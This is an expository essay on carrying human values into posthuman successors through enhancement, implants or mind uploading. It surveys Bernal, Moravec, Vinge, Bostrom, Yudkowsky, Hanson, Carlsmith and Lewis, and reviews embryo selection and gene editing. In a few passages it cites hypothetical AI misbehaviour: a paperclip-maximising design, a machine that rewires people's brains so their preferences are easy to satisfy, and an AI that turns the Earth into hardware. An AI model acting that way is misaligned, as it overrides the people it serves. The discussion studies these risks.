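# Carrying human values into posthuman beings by augmentation, implants or mind uploading

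## The idea of carrying human values into posthuman beings

The superhuman scenario is the proposal that humanity's successors should be humans who have altered themselves, in stages, into beings far more capable than any human, bringing their ideas and values with them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked what people would want if they could have their most extravagant hopes, and answered: "That humans themselves would become their own successors". "Superhuman scenario" is a descriptive label rather than the name of a school of thought, but much of the writing about it comes from transhumanism, which Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* defines as a movement that favours using technology to eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities.

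Advocates want posthuman beings to inherit both human ideas and human values. Ideas are beliefs, knowledge, art and anything else that people can record or teach. Values are what a being cares about for its own sake and would act to bring about. A library can preserve ideas, but preserving values takes more, because a machine could know all of human moral philosophy and have no wish to act on it. The scenario therefore does more than preserve records only if human values survive a change of body, a very large gain in ability, and any competition that follows.

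### What "posthuman" means

Authors have used the word "posthuman" in very different senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) offers a usable test in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, where a posthuman is a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

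A being needs only one capacity beyond human limits to count as posthuman. Somebody who stayed vigorous for four hundred years with an ordinary mind would qualify, and so would a brilliant machine with no interest in people. The definition depends only on ability, not on what a posthuman wants or where it came from. Humanity+ accordingly counts wholly synthetic artificial intelligences as possible posthumans, along with enhanced uploads and heavily augmented biological people, and adds that the word does not imply that no humans remain. The superhuman scenario is distinct because its posthuman minds began as human ones.

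### Three ways of getting there

Self-transformation means changing one's own body and mind by biological means such as drugs, gene editing or new tissue. Bostrom describes how such a life might go, without specifying the technique. At first, the person's bad knee heals, they begin to understand difficult material, and they recall names when they need them. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, they play the saxophone and work on a first novel. These changes all lie within the normal human range. Much later, they celebrate their 170th birthday, work in new art forms, and talk with friends in a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have.

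A brain implant is a device in or on the brain that reads, stimulates or supplements its activity. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, imagined people inventing new mental abilities and plugging them in. The connection might run through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Hardware of this kind that worked as part of the mind would be an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain.

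Uploading means building and running a computer model that reproduces the workings of one person's brain. The best-known description comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), who adapted it in *After Life* from his book *Mind Children*. The patient is fully awake. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, scans the top few millimetres, and writes a program that models that layer. The patient then presses and releases a button that lets the program's signals override those of the living tissue, to compare the two. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies and the person wakes in a new one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted the passage and called the vision horrific.

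### The futures it competes with

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts the long-run possibilities into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These families describe conditions, so they leave open whether a posthuman future's minds grew out of human minds or people built them separately.

If humans stay roughly as they are, their values will pass on through upbringing and culture, changing about as much as they always have. Vinge thought this could happen if computer hardware stopped improving, and that people might see the result as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress. He did not think anyone could choose this outcome, because he argued that every advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures someone else develops it first.

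Separately built AI might instead take over. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not lament this prospect, and he expected human culture to pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Human ideas would survive well in this future, because the machines would start from everything people have written down. It is much less clear whether human values would survive, because that depends on what the builders manage to instil and what the machines later do with it. If humans went extinct without successors, nobody would be left to hold any values, whatever records remained.

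Several of these futures could coexist. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a future in which ordinary people live on Earth in comfortable retirement, supported by fully automated companies whose software contains laws that human voters wrote. Anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human limits must renounce legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the planet.

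### What the early authors expected to survive

The idea predates the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed that people would give up their bodies after sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life. Each brain would sit in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid and fed by an artificial heart and lungs, with its nerves connected to telescopes, wireless receivers and mechanical limbs. Brains would then link electrically to form compound minds. As older members died, their memories and feelings would pass to the group. Living material designed by humans would gradually take over the brain's functions, until the new life kept "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old.

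Bernal expected continuity of consciousness to last, together with the habit of daring and experiment. He cannot have meant values in the strict sense by "spirit", because he predicted in a later chapter that altering the body would alter the mind in ways nobody could foresee at the time of the operation. The sexual instincts would change beyond recognition, and people would call up feelings deliberately to suit the task in hand. "[B]ecoming different we desire something new," he wrote approvingly. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, and thought that perhaps a tenth of the population, scientists and people who thought like them, would separate from the rest. The others might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", run so well that they never noticed they were in one. One of the main obstacles he saw to this split was the scientists' sense of solidarity with everyone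 else, which he expected to weaken with time.

In Moravec's account, an uploaded mind starts out intact, down to its train of thought. Running a thousand times faster than before, it would find the outside world unbearably slow, so one of its first acts would be to reduce its own capacity for boredom. It would next enlarge its memory, then exchange memories and skills with other minds until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". The knowledge survives this process, but the individual more or less dissolves into it. Moravec said little about values until 1994, when he judged that converted humans would probably stay "humanly decent", since nobody would choose to become a psychopath and immortals benefit from a good reputation. He imagined each of them keeping a core of principles that it rarely altered, but he also expected those principles to evolve as beings with less effective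 ones died out. If so, it is hard to see why decency would survive once it stopped being an advantage.

Vinge was the most worried of the group. He distinguished artificial intelligence from what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman through networks, interfaces and direct links to computers. He thought amplification would be easier to achieve, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He had hoped to show that it was also clearly safer, but he ended up unsure. He pointed out that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature designed from nothing might turn out much more benign. This is a problem for the superhuman scenario, which assumes that human descent is what makes successors trustworthy. Vinge also thought that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing or start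 to repeat itself, and he questioned what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had grown enough, would have for the person it used to be. He thought that knowledge, memory and thought, which are mostly ideas, "need never be lost".

Minsky cared about inheritance in a looser sense. He asked whether robots will inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little point in separating "us" from "them", and so little difference between a rebuilt person and a well-made machine. He thought that copying a brain would require reproducing only as much of each part's function as affects the other parts. He also thought that people do not learn very much, and cited experiments, reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which nobody took in and retained more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day for a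 hundred years would yield about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky left open what the new minds should be like and who should decide it, and said that no popular ethical system was fit to answer that question.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on these possibilities. In Psychology Today's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (2000), he started from devices that patients already used, such as cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's tremors. He predicted that by 2029 people would swallow or inject billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, which would settle beside their nerve fibres and feed them a virtual world. Similar machines would travel through the capillaries and record every connection in the brain, so that a computer could run the result. He put the brain's processing power at 20 million billion calculations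 per second, roughly two thousand times Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion instructions, which suggests how rough the inputs to these forecasts were.

Kurzweil thought that a person survives as a pattern of knowledge, skills and personality, which persists while the matter carrying it is replaced, as a ripple keeps its shape around a rock in a stream. He admitted that he would not regard a copy of himself as himself while he was still there to look at it. He expected the distinction between enhanced people and machines to disappear, and asked what difference there could be between a brain extended a trillionfold by implants and a computer that started from a brain scan and grew as much. He said both would be of human origin. That is true, but it settles very little about their values, because every robot is of human origin in Minsky's sense.

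### Why anyone would want it

One motive is to keep pace with machines. Moravec thought it would be dismal to spend a long life "staring stupidly" at artificial minds while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk. He thought a genetically engineered human would still be "a second-rate kind of robot", because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times a second in 1989.

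An obvious reply is that people could keep their bodies and use better tools. Bernal answered that the human constitution must sooner or later become the limiting factor. *new man*, a short online commentary on that passage, dismisses his answer as balderdash, arguing that normal humans could control the same flexible mechanisms just as easily. This is a good objection to Bernal's mechanical limbs, but it has less force against Moravec, who sees the brain controlling the machinery as the bottleneck.

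How urgent this motive is depends on the state of AI, and as of December 2026, AI is well ahead of human augmentation. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while Humanity+ concedes that people do not yet have any way to become posthuman. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Escape from ageing and death is a separate motive that does not depend on the existence of computers. Minsky noted that the average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Because genes contain no plan that the body could use to repair large-scale damage, he expected people to replace worn parts one after another and finally the brain. However, at least three quarters of the audiences he polled informally seemed to think that lives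 were already too long. This motive also has less to do with values than it may appear to, because a person might live for a thousand years and come to care about entirely different things, and values can outlast everyone who now holds them, as they do when families pass them down.

The remaining motive is to reach goods that humans cannot. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, suggests that some valuable ways of living may likewise be beyond humans. Wanting to reach them need not mean giving up present values. Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, some posthuman goods may already be among our values, though we cannot yet appreciate them.

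This last motive is hard to reconcile with the wish to keep pace. Bostrom thinks people may need to explore the posthuman realm carefully and in small steps before they can tell which parts of themselves they would be willing to lose. Someone trying to catch up with machines that are already ahead and improving every few months will be tempted to skip most of those steps.

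## What would count as preserving human values

A person who becomes vastly more capable would probably change in other ways too. Some of those changes would be losses and others improvements, so it is worth defining what preserving human values would mean before asking whether augmentation, implants or mind uploading can do it.

### Ideas and values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what a person chooses from what they want, using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If somebody lets him look inside the boxes, he will ask for box B without any change in his values. A posthuman who knew far more than any human would act strangely for the same reason, so strange behaviour alone doesn't show that its values have changed.

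Tastes can also change without loss. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, made this point in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, as Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind if she came to enjoy another food instead, but she would not want to stop caring about having food she likes.

Books and teaching can pass on moral rules, but Yudkowsky argues that the rules work on human students only because the students already have human drives. He illustrates this with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much somebody wants them. Suppose human wants add up as U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with one term for each of a few hundred drives. Giving a machine ten commandments would, at best, transfer rough copies of the first ten terms. Everything from U11(x) to, say, U245(x) would be missing, so the machine might keep people safe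 by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky adds that the sum is only an illustration, because human psychology does not run on utility functions.

Nobody could write a complete list of human values, because people are often unaware of their own. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, cites psychological research showing this. It is probably the best reason to start from a human mind, since a successor that began as a person would at first have all of the human drives, including those that nobody has noticed.

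### Four tests

Under the content test, a successor preserves human values if it cares about the same things for their own sake.

Under the descent test, a posthuman being's values must have come causally from human values. A mind that evolved around another star and happened to value honesty and friendship would pass a test based on the content of its values but fail this one. Being made by humans is not enough to pass. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, a stock example of a design gone wrong, would fail because nobody ever valued paperclips for their own sake.

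Under the endorsement test, earlier humans would have to approve of the successor's values if they had full information and had thought carefully. This is called reflective endorsement. The successor's own approval is poor evidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make their desires easy to satisfy, leaving everyone content. The philosopher Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, discusses a less sinister version, in which radical enhancement changes the standards by which a person later judges the decision to enhance. They may then be glad of a choice that was wrong by every standard they held when they made it.

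The process test requires that any change in values come from reasons and experience rather than damage or manipulation. In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that this line is hard to draw for anyone who thinks there are no moral facts independent of minds, because on that view an argument and a brain operation are both just causes that alter a brain. He still thinks it matters how values change. He would happily let others try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but he would refuse to let them adjust his neurons directly. It also matters whether people consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and are free to walk away.

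Carlsmith allows exceptions to this rule. He thinks it would be right to fire a dart that permanently made a Nazi kinder if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The test is also hard to apply to young children, who have no settled outlook to respect. Carlsmith describes a child as "somewhere in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent". The first people to enhance or upload themselves would presumably be adults, so the test would be fairly easy to apply to them, but not to new minds they went on to create.

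### One nurse and four successors

Ruth is a nurse who cares about her two sons, about easing her patients' pain and about telling the truth. She is indifferent to the pain of farm animals. Suppose that if she knew all the facts and had years to think, she would come to care about the animals too and keep the rest of her values. Here are four beings she might become, each far more capable than any human.

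- Locked Ruth is an upload whose engineers fixed her values exactly as they stood on the day of the scan.
- Learned Ruth was free to change. Over a century she visited farms, read, argued with friends and came to care about animals.
- Drifted Ruth had the same freedom. Ordinary people came to seem slow and dull to her, she spent more and more time among faster minds, and she gradually stopped caring about anybody's pain. Nobody tampered with her.
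- Rewired Ruth woke up one morning caring about animals, because a technician had altered her implant overnight without asking. He would have done it whatever she valued. She now has exactly the same values as Learned Ruth.

| Successor | Content | Descent | Endorsement | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Ruth | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass (no change) |
| Learned Ruth | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
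| Drifted Ruth | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rewired Ruth | Fail | Fail (for the new value) | Pass | Fail |

Each of the four fails at least one test. If the original Ruth could choose, she would probably pick Learned Ruth, who fails only on content. Learned Ruth and Rewired Ruth have the same values, so telling them apart requires knowing how each came to hold them. Learned Ruth and Drifted Ruth both changed through experience, and only the endorsement test separates them. Whether any of the four would still be Ruth is a separate question about personal identity.

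### Why perfect preservation would be a mistake

Locked Ruth will be indifferent to animals for as long as she exists. A civilisation that froze its values would likewise keep whatever errors they contain. Yudkowsky imagines an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects that people today are making comparable mistakes without knowing it, and suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may be one. If people today could inspect the far future and reject whatever shocked them, they would probably reject some of the improvements.

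Blackford similarly argues that if earlier generations had been better at predicting the future, they might have blocked changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many traditional reasons for going to war. He adds that people's current values usually include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. Children want to grow up, and adults choose to become parents or soldiers, knowing that they will come to care about different things. Preventing the values of people with this openness from changing would therefore go against something they already value.

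### Moral growth and value drift

A change in a being's values is moral growth if its earlier self would endorse the change after careful reflection, and value drift if it would not. It is very hard to tell which of the two is happening.

A later self's approval of the change does not settle whether her values were preserved. Hanson points out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that values typically change at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be pleased with the result. Drifted Ruth would have such a story too, perhaps that she had outgrown a sentimental attachment to suffering animals of her own former species. Asking the earlier self instead gives a veto to someone who may be ignorant or prejudiced.

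Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid both problems by consulting an improved version of the earlier person. He proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would model each living human in as much detail as it needed, then work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had matured further in the company of others. Yudkowsky compares this to giving somebody new knowledge, letting them think for a year, and checking their opinions after another fifty years of growing up. The AI would act where the resulting wishes strongly agreed and leave options open where they did not.

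In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he invented the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

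Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust such a forecast. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Distance ranges from results the person would readily agree with once they heard the explanation to results they would find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that distant selves should have much more power to warn than to command. If people's distant selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today could grasp, that would justify stopping anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it would be a weak reason to fill people's lives with them. He demoted this rule to a possible add-on before he finished the essay, and said he might scrap the whole scheme within a year.

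This definition of growth seems to me only as good as the forecast behind it. Yudkowsky admits that if Fred came from a remote island and spent years catching up on modern knowledge, small accidents along the way could produce different Freds, who would probably design different AIs. If one of these Freds approves of a change and another rejects it, there may be no fact about whether the change is growth or drift. In practice, nobody can run the calculation either. Yudkowsky warns people against acting on a friend's supposed deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are bad at such guesses and too fond of meddling.

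A reader named Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity should not improve itself step by step instead of relying on an AI. Such self-improvement is close to the superhuman scenario. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted the AI to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and that his one piece of advice for afterwards would be to go slowly. Blackford also recommends small steps, with a chance to take stock after each, partly because the first radically enhanced people will have no role models, whereas someone who wants to be a doctor can watch other doctors first.

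Small steps let a person judge each change, but they do not rule out drift. Drifted Ruth could have approved of every step when she took it, because each one was small by the standards of the person she had become by then. The original Ruth would still reject the result. To guard against this, somebody would have to keep comparing the latest version with the first one as well as the previous one.

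A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks humanity should not allow much drift in its values until it can judge particular directions of drift in detail, which they hope philosophy and technology will eventually make possible. They accept that this progress might never come and that waiting might permanently stifle the future, but think it is worth spending more than ten of the next billion years to find out.

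### Hanson's baseline

Hanson thinks people who fear changed successors are comparing them with a future in which human values stay much the same, which was never possible. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog, rests on three assumptions: culture can shape humans in very different ways; cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change; and those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, humanity's descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody ever builds an advanced AI or uploads a brain.

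In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson adds that parents have always tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success". When change speeds up and lifespans do not shrink, more people live to see powerful younger generations whose values they dislike. Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for people who would prevent this by controlling everything that affects values. He is wary of the power they would need but concedes that their approach deserves consideration.

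*Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012) treats conflict with superintelligent successors as a familiar conflict between generations. It favours contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Such contracts might preserve behaviour, but they cannot do much to preserve values in the strict sense. For example, payment could get an heir to maintain a temple, but not to believe in its god.

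Values have always changed, but that does not show that the changes were good or that posthuman change would be acceptable. The commenter who wants to wait compares value drift to ageing, which has also happened to everyone so far and is still a problem.

The size of the change also matters. One reply to Hanson's 2012 comment was that human generations have disagreed about which god to worship or which enemies it is acceptable to kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. This is a good objection to treating AI as just another generation, but a weaker one to the superhuman scenario. Another reply in the same discussion was that Hanson's argument makes more sense for emulations of human brains, because nobody has to work out how to give them human values.

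Until now, however, drift has been limited because every baby starts with roughly the same kind of brain as babies had thousands of years ago, whatever its parents believe. People who could redesign the brain could change that starting point too. Hanson would probably be less worried by this. In his September 2025 post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he argues that culture already makes human desires very pliable, and that arguments for expecting disaster from changed AIs would apply equally to any changed descendants. He has also suggested that copying minds directly could keep new generations closer to old ones than raising children does.

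A reader of the 2025 post answered with an analogy to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, but an engineer who understands an engine's design can still improve it. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. On this view, it matters a great deal whether posthumans change their values deliberately and with understanding, or the changes just happen to them.

Hanson is right that zero change is the wrong standard. A fair standard would be the values that ordinary humans will hold after a century or two of rapid change, which may be very unlike today's. But this is no reason to welcome Drifted Ruth, and people who foresee a loss may still want to prevent it.

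### Lewis's conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis worried about the opposite danger, that one generation might control the values of all later ones. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is the power of some humans over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones, and that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well." He predicted that a generation would eventually learn to design its descendants, and that a few of its members, whom he called the conditioners, would decide what everyone afterwards cares about. Later generations may have wonderful machines, but the conditioners will already have decided how they use them.

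Parents and teachers have always shaped the young. Lewis thought this was legitimate because they answered to the same objective moral law as their pupils, which he called the Tao. He compared them to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The conditioners no longer believe in any such law, so he compared them to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He gives the example of a Roman father telling his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. A father who believes this is passing on what he takes to be the truth, while one who only finds it useful for his son to believe it is conditioning him.

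Carlsmith thinks Lewis has noticed a real danger but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty and be glad to exist. Choosing Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she resembles him, because Alice already has values that give her reason to object. Lewis conflates the two cases. Carlsmith also denies that Bob is less free because somebody foresaw what he would choose. Bob still chooses using his own motives and reasoning, and his creator's freedom in making him does not reduce his own.

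Lewis also argued that people who can redesign the sense of duty cannot use duty to decide how to redesign it, because duty is itself what they are deciding whether to change. Carlsmith replies that they can consult what they care about now. Someone who loves joy has an obvious reason not to learn to love cruelty instead, since that would lead to less joy. This seems right, and it also applies to people who edit themselves. But it protects people's present values only from changes they can recognise as bad by those values, and the gradual changes in Drifted Ruth might not look bad until it was too late.

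Carlsmith thinks creating happy people is not always innocent. A dictator might fill the future with contented copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Uploading would make this much easier, since software can be copied. Carlsmith also thinks one generation can't avoid the problem by refusing to influence its heirs, because chance, natural selection and other people would then shape them instead. He thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to make such choices, and should first become much wiser and find fair and inclusive ways of making them.

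In the superhuman scenario, Lewis's worry conflicts with the wish to preserve values. The more exactly the first posthumans passed on their values, the more completely they would rule everyone after them. Locked Ruth and a million copies of her would easily pass the content test, but her sons' descendants would have no say in what the copies cared about.

### Whose values?

Unlike Ruth, humanity has many sets of values. Blackford grants that people everywhere have tended to value the survival and security of their own societies, love their kin and feel some empathy for outsiders. Beyond this, he sees great variety, and some disagreements within modern societies seem permanent to him. A successor that kept only these shared values would lack most of what any particular person cares about.

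Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive and seeing where they agree. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. To explain why he would not just use his own values, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear that they may be mistaken about something. He would advise them to consult all of humanity rather than their own creed, so he thinks he should do the same.

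The proposal gives minorities no guarantees. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might exclude the other 20%, or allow anyone with a computer to create minds and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

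He also considered giving each individual their own extrapolated wish, but rejected it as a starting point because, he argued, a collective system could later decide to become an individual one, but not the other way round. He also worried that a system that faithfully amplified a six-month-old's present wishes might produce a kind of super-infant, since a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

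Without intervention, the superhuman scenario would be an individual system of this kind, since each person who changed would bring their own values with them. That avoids the need for worldwide agreement, but it makes the order in which people change very important. If only a tenth of the population changed, as Bernal guessed, the posthuman world would begin with only their values, even if each of them kept those values perfectly. Everyone else would depend on that tenth caring about them.

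## Changing one's own body and mind

Biological self-transformation looks like the safest of the three routes because it starts with a living person whose values are already in place, but it may not take anyone far enough, soon enough. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2024) surveys the options. Benson-Tilsen believes that nobody alive today can work out how to build advanced AI safely, and that much cleverer people might. He wants a large number of people seven standard deviations above the average, where one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average, and one in a trillion is seven above. A trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. By Bostrom's definition, posthuman cognition would begin somewhere around this level of intelligence. An average person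 who gained two or three standard deviations would only join the cleverest 2% or 0.1% of people today.

### Drugs

A commenter on the survey knew of no drug that significantly enhances anything beyond alertness. Benson-Tilsen cites a general reason to expect this, known as Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the brain but did not, the change probably brings no net benefit to survival and reproduction. Bostrom has proposed a similar test for enhancements. Memory drugs that raise acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, look doubtful by that test, because brains would presumably already make more of it if doing so had only benefits.

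The law that evolution would already have made any easy improvement to the brain has exceptions. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a prehistoric famine but would do little harm to someone with plenty of food. One commenter also objected that evolution takes time and may simply not have finished. Benson-Tilsen hopes somebody might find signalling molecules that switch on whole networks of genes and so let adults learn as easily as children. He says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense, and adults may have permanently lost the necessary long-range connections. A drug that worked would have the great advantage of working in people who are already adults.

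### Choosing and editing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The couple then picks the embryo with the highest score. A simple formula gives the expected gain in IQ points:

gain ≈ 15 × i × √(v/2)

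Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch is typically above the batch's average. The formula halves v because genetic variation among siblings is only about half that among strangers. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation, which gives a gain of 5.7 points.

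Published estimates are close to this. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis that simulated 100,000 families, estimates a gain of 6 points. It also notes that a person's result typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* put the gain at about 3 points with the best polygenic score available in 2016, and the ceiling for scores of this type at 9. More embryos would help only a little. With a hundred to choose from, the formula gives about 9 points instead of 5.7.

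Even these estimated gains may be too high. Emily Merchant, in UC Davis's Letters and Science magazine, argues that such scores partly reflect family circumstances. The latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. The 5% figure is the relevant one for choosing among a couple's embryos, because they are siblings.

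Benson-Tilsen expects far more from germline engineering, which changes or selects DNA before development starts, so that every cell in the child carries the result. One version repeats the selection many times in laboratory cells before any pregnancy. A genetic score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at about 0.35, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by more than three, or about 50 points. This assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in combinations that no human has carried. It also assumes that the score measures the effects of genes and not upbringing, which Merchant disputes. The main technical bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Nobody can yet fully recreate the patterns of marks found in sperm, eggs and newly fertilised embryos in cells grown in a dish.

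Direct editing has moved faster. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used it in human embryos. Scientific American describes a preprint whose investigators chose their target genes because they were well studied, not for any therapeutic benefit. The investigators wrote that "translation to a clinical context remains premature."

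Undark (2026) names three American startups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin is testing its methods on cells and targets genes that cause disease. The journalist Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive, another of the three, describes a similar purpose, and that its founder says it will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows the technology is safe. When NPR (2025) covered Manhattan Genomics, American regulations prohibited editing embryos that could become babies, though some observers expected the Trump administration to relax them. Repairing one faulty gene is a much smaller task than raising intelligence,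 which depends on thousands of variants.

A child conceived in 2027 would turn twenty in 2047. One commenter, who researched this field for a few years before switching to AI alignment, thinks that germline engineering could achieve a lot over several generations, but that there isn't nearly enough time for even one. Benson-Tilsen thinks there probably is enough time. The commenter's view looks more plausible, because AI is advancing much faster than any of these methods.

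Embryo engineering also isn't self-transformation, because it changes a child, who cannot consent, and leaves the parents as they are. The parents still pass on their values through upbringing. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity, but somebody has to decide what counts as sane, which brings back Lewis's worry about one generation designing the next.

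### Changing an adult brain

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors would send editing molecules into the brain to alter many gene variants in as many neurons as they could reach. An encouraging but small precedent came in 2025, when, according to The Irish Times, a baby recovered from a potentially lethal genetic disorder after treatment with custom-made base editors. That treatment corrected one gene in the liver, which injected molecules reach easily.

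Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing an adult's genes could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes are active during childhood and inactive later, some cells never receive the edits, and the editing tools damage DNA. No biological method has yet raised a healthy adult's general intelligence by even one standard deviation.

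Another possibility is to add neurons to the brain. Benson-Tilsen describes growing more than a hundred million in the laboratory and implanting them in a person. That number is under 1% of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex. Researchers have tried something similar on a smaller scale to treat brain damage, but nobody knows whether it would make a healthy person cleverer, or by how much. The commenter who had worked in the field thinks it is harder than Benson-Tilsen imagines, because new neurons must connect correctly in an adult brain, and wrongly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

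The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has a related plan, aimed more at survival than intelligence. He wants to replace the ageing neocortex, the brain's outer layer, a small piece at a time with young tissue grown from stem cells. He argues that a slow enough replacement would let mental functions move into neighbouring tissue, as they sometimes do in people with slow-growing brain tumours, who can lose a lot of cortex and notice very little. His grafting experiments so far have been in mice. ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds ambitious health research, hired him in 2024.

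New tissue lacks the old tissue's memories and habits, so anything stored in a piece of cortex has to move elsewhere before surgeons remove that piece. Values may be less at risk than memories. Benson-Tilsen describes the structures beneath the cortex as especially "value-laden", and replacing the neocortex would leave these structures in place. But much of what people care about is tied to particular people and places, and someone who lost their memories of them might keep a capacity for love without remembering whom they loved.

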